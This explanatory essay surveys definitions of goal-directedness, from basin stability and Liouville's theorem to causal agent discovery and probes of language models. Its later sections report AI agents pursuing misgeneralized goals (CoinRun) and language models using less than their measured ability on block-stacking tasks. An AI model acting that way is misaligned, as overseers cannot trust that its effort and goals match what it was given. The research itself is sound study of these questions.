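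The temperature of a metal bar can vary from point to point, so the bar's state has infinitely many dimensions, and ordinary volume has no useful counterpart in such a space. Suppose a basin consists of the patterns in which every point is in the lower half of the possible temperature range. If an observer records the temperature at 10 points, the basin covers (1/2)¹⁰ of the possible records, or about 0.1 percent. At 100 points the fraction is less than 10⁻³⁰, and it falls toward zero as the observer adds more.

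### Basin stability

These difficulties go away once someone chooses a *measure*, which assigns a weight to each region of the state space. A measure for droplets might give equal weight to equal ranges of radius. Anyone who then switches to volume has to carry those weights over, so the droplets that evaporate still make up 50 percent of the total.

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, used such weights to define *basin stability*, the probability that a system returns to an attractor after a random and possibly large disturbance. The traditional method measures only how fast the system returns after a tiny disturbance.

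One of their examples is a simple model of the Amazon. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, so a forest helps produce the rain it needs. If forest cover is above a critical level, it moves toward a stable level, and if it is below the critical level, the trees die out and leave a savanna. Suppose the stable level is 80 percent cover, and the critical level rises from 20 to 60 percent as the climate dries. If a disturbance is equally likely to leave any amount of cover, the forest's basin stability falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Its speed of recovery from a tiny disturbance doesn't change, so the traditional method doesn't detect this loss of stability.

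Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, write the definition as

S(A) = μ(B(A)),

where A is an attractor, B(A) is its basin, and μ is a measure with a total weight of 1. To estimate S, a researcher draws N starting states at random according to μ, simulates each one, and calculates the fraction that end up at A. The standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N), however many dimensions the system has. With 500 starting states it is never more than about 0.022.

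In 2014, some of the same researchers applied the method to a model of the Northern European power grid, with 236 nodes and 320 transmission lines. A grid works only if its generators turn in step. The researchers knocked one node at a time into 500 random states and measured its basin stability as the share of trials in which the whole grid got back in step. Nodes in or next to dead ends, which a single line connects to the rest of the grid, tended to have low basin stability. Adding 27 lines to connect the dead ends significantly raised the basin stability of 30 nodes and left none below 0.30, though two nodes fell from high to middling.

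### Who chooses the weights

For the power grid, the researchers gave equal weight to every state in a large box of phases and frequencies. They chose the box because it clearly separated cases where the basin covers less than half of the space, about half, or all of it. This is a sensible way to make the result easy to see, but it isn't based on which faults a grid actually suffers.

The forest's score can change greatly with the weights, even when the trees, soil and rain stay the same. With a stable level of 80 percent cover and a critical level of 60, the forest scored 0.4 when every amount of cover was equally likely. It scores 1 if the only disturbances are small fires that leave between 70 and 80 percent cover, and 0 if they are logging operations that always leave less than half the land forested.

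Patterns across many systems can depend less on the choice of perturbations than single scores do. Menck and colleagues also studied networks of 100 chaotic oscillators and found that regular networks return to synchrony more reliably than random ones. They drew each oscillator's starting state from a box measuring 30 by 30 by 40 units. Other boxes, including one with sides of 16 units, made no qualitative difference.

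Researchers describe the weights in different ways. Menck and colleagues call basin stability a property of the system that contains no information about outside disturbances, so they suggest combining it with uneven weights. For Schultz and colleagues, the measure "encodes our knowledge" of which disturbances are likely. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) says that researchers have to choose the class of perturbations in advance. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping cascades* (2020) says that researchers must cover the starting states uniformly to read a basin's volume as a probability. But the droplet example shows that coverage can only be uniform with respect to a chosen variable.

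Some disputes about a basin's size come from measurement error rather than a free choice, so a critic can't use them to show that basin size is arbitrary. In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2025) simulated soft disks that push each other apart until they settle. With more than about 64 disks, two widely used algorithms almost never took a starting arrangement to the right resting place. These errors made the basins look fractal and led to overestimates of their volumes. The path of steepest descent determines the basins' actual shape, which a more accurate algorithm recovered.

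### Liouville's theorem

Physics seems to offer a measure that nobody has to choose. In classical mechanics, the state of an isolated system consists of the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every particle. Liouville's theorem is that the volume of any set of states, measured in these variables, stays constant as the system moves.

For example, suppose particles of mass 1 drift along a line with no forces on them. The states with positions from 0 to 1 and momenta from 1 to 2 form a square with an area of 1. After one unit of time, the slowest particles have moved 1 unit and the fastest have moved 2, so the square has become a slanted parallelogram. Its base and height are still 1, and so is its area. It keeps getting longer and thinner, but its area never changes. A set of states of identical frictionless oscillators doesn't stretch. As *Evolution of Phase Space Probabilities*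 explains, the set rotates and is back where it started after one period.

The proof in *Liouville's Theorem* calculates how fast a volume grows. If H is the system's energy, a position *q* changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and its momentum *p* changes at the rate −∂H/∂q. Each such pair contributes

∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0

to the growth rate, so any spreading in position exactly offsets a squeezing in momentum.

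Friction breaks this balance. The velocity of the marble in its bowl changes at the rate −*x* − *v*, and the −*v* term adds −1 to the growth rate. Any set of the marble's states therefore shrinks to 37 percent of its area after one unit of time and to less than 1 percent after five. This shrinking lets a large basin end up in a small target, and it happens only because the description leaves out the molecules that carry away the heat.

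If every state in some basin of an isolated system is in the target an hour later, the target must be at least as large as the basin, because those states still have the volume they started with. *Jaynes on Entropy* derives the second law of thermodynamics the same way. A machine can reliably take any state fitting description A to some state fitting description B only if B covers at least as much volume as A. Flint wants a closed system whose target is smaller than its basin, but no closed classical system can meet that condition in the full state space. An isolated system confined to a limited volume of states also can't settle permanently. Almost every state eventually comes back arbitrarily close to where it began, so after an extremely long time the house in the sealed chamber would be a pile of bricks again.

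### Choosing the large-scale variables

The builders in the chamber still build a house. Suppose the bricks can start in any of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely arrangements and always end in the same one. Liouville's theorem then requires the rest of the chamber to spread over at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as many states. Adding about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat to the air at room temperature is enough, and a resting person gives off about 100 joules every second. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explains that optimization can reduce the entropy of only part of a system, and the entropy of the rest must increase to compensate.

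Flint's closed systems therefore have small targets only in large-scale variables that someone has to select, such as the positions of the bricks. A reader of Flint's essay argued that the verdict depends largely on whether the target seems to the observer like a natural class, and that this depends on what the observer is used to seeing.

Physicists often group microscopic states into cells and track only which cell a system is in. *Convergence, and lack of convergence, of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium* (2024) introduces a way to blur the details without using cells. If the motion mixes states thoroughly enough, the blurred distribution converges to the one for thermal equilibrium, so the approach to equilibrium in such systems doesn't depend on how cells are drawn. But Flint excluded equilibrium as a target because nearly every state belongs to it, and this result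 doesn't identify the variables in which a house is a small target.

### What the perturbation clause adds

Flint's definition also requires the system to keep heading for its target despite perturbations. Kosoy called this requirement redundant. Pushing a marble puts it in a new state. If that state is in the basin, the marble goes to the target by the definition of a basin. If it isn't, Flint's definition doesn't require the marble to return.

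This is correct for a single push. A series of disturbances can push a system out of its basin even if it could recover from each one alone, because it may not have time to recover between them, and the basin alone doesn't determine how long recovery takes. At its stable level of 80 percent cover, the forest can recover from a fire that destroys 15 percentage points. Two such fires in quick succession leave it at 50 percent, below the critical level, and it becomes savanna.

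The clause adds much more when a disturbance changes how the system works. A ruler across the marble's path, a flat side on the marble or a dead battery in a robot changes the rule that takes one state to the next, so the old basin doesn't show what will happen under the new rule. A ball with a robot differs most from a ball alone under disturbances of this kind.

A theorist could instead treat the ruler as part of the state. Flint's states are arrangements of atoms, so a bowl with a ruler in it is just another state, and Kosoy's objection then applies in full. But the size of the basin now depends on how much weight bowls with rulers get compared with bowls without them, so the theorist has to choose a measure over states instead of a list of disturbances.

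The choice of disturbances can decide which system scores higher. Suppose a theorist tests a marble heading for the bottom of a bowl and a mouse heading for cheese with four disturbances: a push, a ruler in the way, a temperature of −40 degrees and a lack of oxygen. The marble copes with everything except the ruler, while the mouse copes only with the push and the ruler, so the marble scores three and the mouse two. If the theorist adds a brick, a ditch and a ridge, which stop the marble but not the mouse, the mouse scores five and the marble still scores three.

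Allowing only small disturbances doesn't solve the problem. Another reader of Flint's essay pointed out that a tiny change, such as flicking a switch, can turn a powerful optimizer into something that doesn't optimize. Flicking a switch may move less matter than putting a ruler in a bowl, so anyone who wants to count the flick as the larger disturbance must already know which part of the system does the optimizing.

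What counts as part of the system and what counts as a disturbance can also depend on the chosen target. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a satellite that fires rockets to stay in orbit. If the target is the orbit, the rockets belong to the system and air resistance is a disturbance. These roles are reversed if the target is wreckage on the ground.

### Natural measures and actual disturbances

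A defender can first point out that the volume in Liouville's theorem solves the coordinate problem for mechanical systems. If someone replaces a ball's position *x* with *x*³, the matching momentum changes from *p* to *p*/(3*x*²). The new coordinates stretch position by a factor of 3*x*² and shrink momentum by the same factor, so every area stays the same and the method that shrank the droplet's basin doesn't work here.

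However, this measure also rules out small targets in closed systems, so a defender who adopts it still has to choose which part of the system to apply it to. It also doesn't help with a quantity like forest cover, which has no momentum.

The better defense takes the weights from the disturbances a system actually meets. Records of fires, droughts and logging show how often a forest loses a given amount of cover. These frequencies don't depend on coordinates. If 30 percent of disturbances leave a droplet with less than half the maximum radius, the same 30 percent leave it with less than an eighth of the maximum volume. Using actual disturbances also shortens the list of obstacles, since a field mouse often meets stones and ditches but rarely runs out of oxygen.

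On this approach, a system's score depends on where it is. A mouse moved to a cold store becomes less goal-directed before the cold has changed anything inside it. A marble in a house where it only ever gets nudged scores 1, so this defense doesn't exclude it. The defender must also decide how much of the past to use when estimating how often disturbances occur. Chainsaws have been far more common in the Amazon over the last fifty years than over the ten thousand before them, and neither period gives a frequency for a disturbance that has never happened.

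## Whether dependence on an observer's choices defeats the definitions

Judgments of simplicity depend on a language, limits on goals depend on a list of variables, and basin sizes depend on a choice of weights. Abel and colleagues argue that every definition requires such choices, which they call a reference frame and regard as arbitrary. If they are right, better definitions will never remove the observer's choices, so it is important to know how much harm they do.

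### Four commitments behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues start from a definition of agency that requires a system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can't check any of these conditions without first making a choice.

The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the problem of drawing a boundary between an agent and its environment. The stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The same problem arises in software. If a learning program passes images through a neural network before choosing an action, an observer can treat the whole network as the agent, or only the last few layers as the agent and the rest as its environment. Even the program's optimal policy can depend on this choice.

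The source of an action is unclear when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. The wall falls, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. To justify treating the wall and the bird differently, an observer needs a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables the observer includes.

The third condition requires a rule about which goals are meaningful, as the broken thermostat illustrates. The fourth requires a rule about what counts as adapting. For example, a policy that always gives the same response to the same input might count as adapting because its output changes when its input does, or might not count because it never changes the rule it follows.

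Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical". They give no mathematical definition of a reference frame and leave a formal proof to later work. Some of their supporting claims are weaker than their conclusion. For example, they claim only that in some cases two plausible choices of variables give different verdicts about the source of action. All plausible frames could still give the same verdict on many systems.

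The choice of boundary is the least worrying of the four. A person holding a stick weighs more than the person alone, but that doesn't make weight arbitrary, because these are the weights of two different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

Rajcic and Søgaard examine particular measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, and similarly conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal an objective property of the system. One of their reasons is that the usual causal models assume a single agent in a world that does not react to it. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Game theory can describe the race, but only with further assumptions about what the mice know, and the calculation grows exponentially with the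 number of possible decisions. If researchers use a simpler model and find no goal, the model may be the reason.

Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that such measures may be useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they are suitable. Their criticism is also less damaging than it sounds, because fit can be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but not on what a locksmith would prefer.

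### Velocity is relative too

Suppose a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometers per hour through a train moving at 100. The passenger's speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. The question "How fast?" has no answer until someone chooses a frame, but after that the answer is a matter of fact. At everyday speeds, we convert between the two frames by adding or subtracting the train's speed. Some facts are the same in every frame, such as whether two passengers walking toward each other will collide.

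Once an observer has fixed a frame, definitions of goal-directedness also give definite answers that do not depend on what anyone would prefer. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 for goals about cheese and 0.69 for goals about its own movements.

There is no general rule for converting a score for one target variable into a score for another. A mouse's score for getting cheese doesn't determine its score for staying warm, so an observer who wants the second score has to measure it separately. Conversion works better for some other choices. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can alter a description length, and an observer who switches from a droplet's radius to its volume can convert the weights.

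A few verdicts stay the same under many of the observer's choices. A mouse that picks each available direction with equal probability scores 0 for every utility function, because assuming a goal never predicts its choices better than guessing. The score is 0 whichever targets the observer selects, although the observer still has to say which directions were available.

A verdict about goal-directedness can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary, just as a velocity can. A passenger who wants to know when the train will arrive has a good reason to use its speed relative to the ground. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also raise the possibility of selecting frames by how well they predict or explain behavior, and if that works, the choice isn't arbitrary.

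### Real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) had already offered a way to judge descriptions by their predictive power without making their truth depend on the observer. According to the paper, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every point, whether or not anybody can find that description.

Geometry Matters illustrates this with Tyler Millhouse's images of a checkerboard. Each image takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed, and the clean checkerboard compresses to 1 kilobyte. As noise gradually covers the squares, the compressed size rises to 19, 30, 46, 58 and finally 65 kilobytes, where compression saves nothing. The pattern therefore comes in degrees, but how much of it remains depends on the image and not on the observer.

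Goals can be patterns in the same sense. Suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves in each position. Recording a move without any theory of the player takes 5 bits. If assuming that she wants to win lets an observer give each move she makes a probability of 1/4, recording a move takes only 2 bits. Over a thousand moves, this saves 3,000 bits. The goal describes a real pattern if stating it and the method for turning it into predictions takes fewer than 3,000 bits.

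Several such patterns can exist in the same behavior. Dennett imagines two people who see different patterns in the same data and use them to bet on what will come next. Their predictions sometimes conflict, but both win more often than they would by chance. He counts both patterns as real, but he doesn't count every pattern someone might propose, since a person who bet on a pattern that wasn't there would make no profit.

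Some philosophers want a stricter test. McAllister points out that empirical data contain many patterns, which makes it hard to tell which ones are evidence of something in the world. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) says that *Real Patterns* leaves unclear how much realism Dennett intended, and proposes that a physical system has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. With a long enough table, someone could match the vibrations of a wall to the moves of a chess game, but the table would supply all the information about the game. Whether a program is short again depends on the language it is written in, though this matters little if the table runs to millions of bits.

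However, compression alone doesn't separate goals from mechanisms. The lectern's staying where it is is a real pattern, but the rule "it stays put" describes that pattern perfectly well. To show that a goal adds something, an observer needs a situation where the goal and the rule predict different things.

### Changing what an action leads to

Suppose an observer records a thermostat throughout January and then writes an indicator utility function that gives 1 to whatever the thermostat did. The function has no entry for a history that continues into February, so it doesn't predict what the thermostat will do then. The observer could add an entry for "on" or for "off", but both would fit January equally well. By contrast, "it keeps the room near 20 degrees" predicts that the heating will come on when the room is cold, and that prediction could be wrong.

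This doesn't contradict the theorem of McGregor and colleagues, which assumes that the observer already knows the system's whole policy and so has nothing left to predict. Real observers see only a small sample of a system's behavior.

But the rule "heating on below the setting" predicts when the heating comes on in February just as well as the goal does. Their predictions would differ if the heating affected the room differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Discovering Agents* to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

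The main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and tries to go left or right. It moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Trying to go right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while trying to go left gets it with probability 0.3.

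Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. The two probabilities swap, and left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the ice, will start trying to go left. A mouse that just wants to turn right will keep turning right, even though the two mice behaved identically before the ice changed.

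Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The experimenter changes the rule for one variable at a time and checks which other rules change in response. If the mouse's rule for choosing a direction changes, the direction is a decision. To find out whether the mouse cares about position for its own sake, the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese. If changes to the ice then stop affecting the mouse's choices, position was only a means of getting cheese.

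The test excludes systems that have the right effect only by chance. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any object could, but it doesn't adapt if someone widens the pipe. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices could misclassify such a rock, because it considers only what a system actually does. The marble also fails the new test, because it would roll to the bottom of the bowl whatever effects reaching the bottom had.

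The thermostat isn't an agent on its own either, because if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it still switches the cooler on in a cold room. However, designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. For the same reason, the process of training a policy is an agent, but the learned policy generally isn't one once training has ended. A trained Go network, which looked like a clear agent by description length, would therefore probably not count as one on its own. Kenton and colleagues regard the need to include the creation process as an insight into where simple systems get their goal-directedness. The verdict also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, but the two verdicts don't conflict because they are about different systems.

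*Discovering Agents* acknowledges that the choice of variables also matters. In its example of a mouse seeking cheese, the mouse's position will look like the final goal if the model includes position but leaves out the cheese. In another example, a learning system has an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this system has two agents, one that follows the critic's advice and one that tries to make accurate estimates. A model with fewer variables has a single agent that tries to get reward.

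However, not every choice of variables is acceptable. Kenton and colleagues recommend variables that researchers know how to measure and change, and that are logically independent, so that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. Logical independence gives researchers a reason to exclude the indicator function's target even if they don't know the system's goal. "The mouse did what its policy says" can't be true if the mouse did anything else, so it is not logically independent of the mouse's action.

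Tests of this kind can reveal a great deal about a system's beliefs. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent's optimal decisions across a wide enough range of changed conditions reveal which variables influence its utility and with what probabilities. The proof relies on finding the point where the best decision switches. If a mouse switches from right to left as soon as the chance of cheese on the left exceeds 70 percent, it is acting as if the chance on the right is 70 percent. But the theorem requires optimal decisions under every mixture of the possible changes, far more than any experimenter could observe.

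### Moving the coin

An experiment shows how a new situation can distinguish between two goals that fit an agent's earlier behavior equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "it wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the end" predicted the same behavior.

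The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This was evidence against the coin being the agent's goal, even though only the coin had ever earned it a reward.

The agent might still have been trying either to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so "move right" predicted its behavior better. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimated future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the actor, which chose the actions, seemed to have learned different goals, so the goal attributed to the system depended on which part was examined.

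Where the coin appeared in training also affected what the agent learned. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin in later tests. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to pursue coins anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues also applied the method of Orseau and colleagues to a gridworld in which any open square could be the goal. One policy kept going to the square where the goal had been during training, even after the goal had moved. The method gave it a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent, which is the right result because the policy was competently pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. Another policy had memorized a route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. The method gave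 it a probability of about 7 percent.

Measures that score behavior in a single set of situations can miss such differences. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a true goal from one that is merely correlated with it.

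No finite number of tests can eliminate every rival goal. In CoinRun, "get the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise run to the end" fits both the training levels and the first test. But the rival goals in CoinRun can imply different behavior in situations that nobody has tried yet, whereas no experiment could distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by ten. In this respect, the CoinRun goals are like the hypotheses that emeralds are green and that they are grue.

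### Looking inside the system

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing test situations by examining a system's internal states. Xu and Rivera showed that a classifier could distinguish language models trained on every token from those trained on one token per sequence. They then applied it to models trained on ten tokens per sequence, which were absent from its training data, and it placed them between the other two groups. This suggests that the classifier had learned a graded property rather than just memorizing two categories, though Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary.

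Rajcic and Søgaard tested a different kind of probe, using classifiers to predict which task a network had learned from its raw weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds were in different places. Linear and nonlinear classifiers both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in weights, because networks can achieve the same goal in many different ways.

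The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. A network's weights determine what it does, so if networks trained on the two tasks behave differently, their weights contain that difference. Someone could probably tell the tasks apart by running each network on a few points from both. The failure shows that these classifiers couldn't extract the difference from a list of numbers, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might be responsible. Raw weights are also especially difficult to interpret because different lists of weights can compute the same thing. For example, ten interchangeable units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, each with a different list of weights, without changing what the network computes. Xu and Rivera used internal activity instead of weights, so the two results don't contradict each other.

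A second objection from Rajcic and Søgaard is harder to answer. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese may respond only to something yellow. A probe of its brain would find "yellow", while its surroundings determine whether yellow things are cheese. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in an agent they had trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Even a perfect probe of this agent might find only "yellow", and an observer would have to consider the training mazes to understand why it had gone to lines.

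### Measurements on language models

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores a model by how much of its ability it uses for a given goal:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10 percent, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. A tower of two randomly picked blocks averages 15 centimeters. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 17 centimeters but its towers average 16.5, it scores 0.75.

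The researchers estimated each model's full ability by testing each part of the task separately. In March and April 2025 they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then measured each only once. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

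The models ranked in roughly the same order on four building tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This is some evidence of a stable property that doesn't depend on one choice of task, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance only somewhat.

The scores still depend on how researchers divide a task into parts, and a different division might reveal unused ability that the first missed. They also cover only the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal it acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short.

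*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with internal probes. The researchers asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

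A key affected the model's behavior even in grids with no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who tested the model only in empty grids would have had no reason to suspect that keys affected its behavior.

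The researchers used the probes to try to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. For 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7 percent of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear one. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been good moves in the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid, and a purely behavioral test would count the resulting mistakes against it.

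This evidence has limits. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5 percent in the reconstructed one, so the real grid was the better guide to its behavior overall. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity. Altering single layers at the points where a probe had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model uses the map at the points where the probe found it.

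### Choosing the tests

An experimenter running these tests also has to decide where to put the coin, how long to let a mouse learn about the ice, and what to train a probe to look for. If the experimenter can make these choices freely, the verdict could in principle be as arbitrary as before.

An observer's choices can distort an average. Suppose the CoinRun agent plays 100 levels, 90 of which have the coin at the end. The hypothesis "It wants the coin" will predict its behavior well in at least 90 of them, so its average accuracy will be high. If the coin is in the middle of 90 levels instead, the same hypothesis will have a low average accuracy. The same problem arose in choosing which disturbances to weigh when measuring robustness. It largely disappears if the experimenter reports the two kinds of level separately, because the agent's behavior in each kind doesn't depend on how many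 of the other kind there were.

It also matters when someone states the goal. The indicator function is trivial because someone writes it after seeing the behavior. A goal that someone states before the coin moves can fail, and a doubter can move the coin. The hybrid goal of getting the coin at the end and otherwise running to the end would have passed the first test if someone had proposed it beforehand, but it would then have had to pass the next test too.

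A doubter who chooses the tests can make any system fail by making the conditions harsh enough. A mouse at −40 degrees doesn't reach its cheese, but this shows only that it can't. To tell whether a system isn't pursuing a goal or can't achieve it, we have to estimate its abilities, which brings back the problem of how to divide a task into parts. Choosing how much time to allow for learning raises the same difficulty. Someone who doesn't know that an electrician has rewired a light switch will press the wrong side at first, and under a definition that allowed only one attempt, they would wrongly count as not wanting the light on.

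Probes leave the observer a different kind of choice, which is what labels to use. The researchers who reconstructed the grids trained their probes to label each square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. A probe with those labels can't show that the model pursues keys. Researchers can check a probe against behavior it wasn't trained on, and they can change the internal states it reads to see whether the behavior changes accordingly. But both checks test only the labels they started with, so they would miss a goal that nobody thought to label, however well the probe performed.
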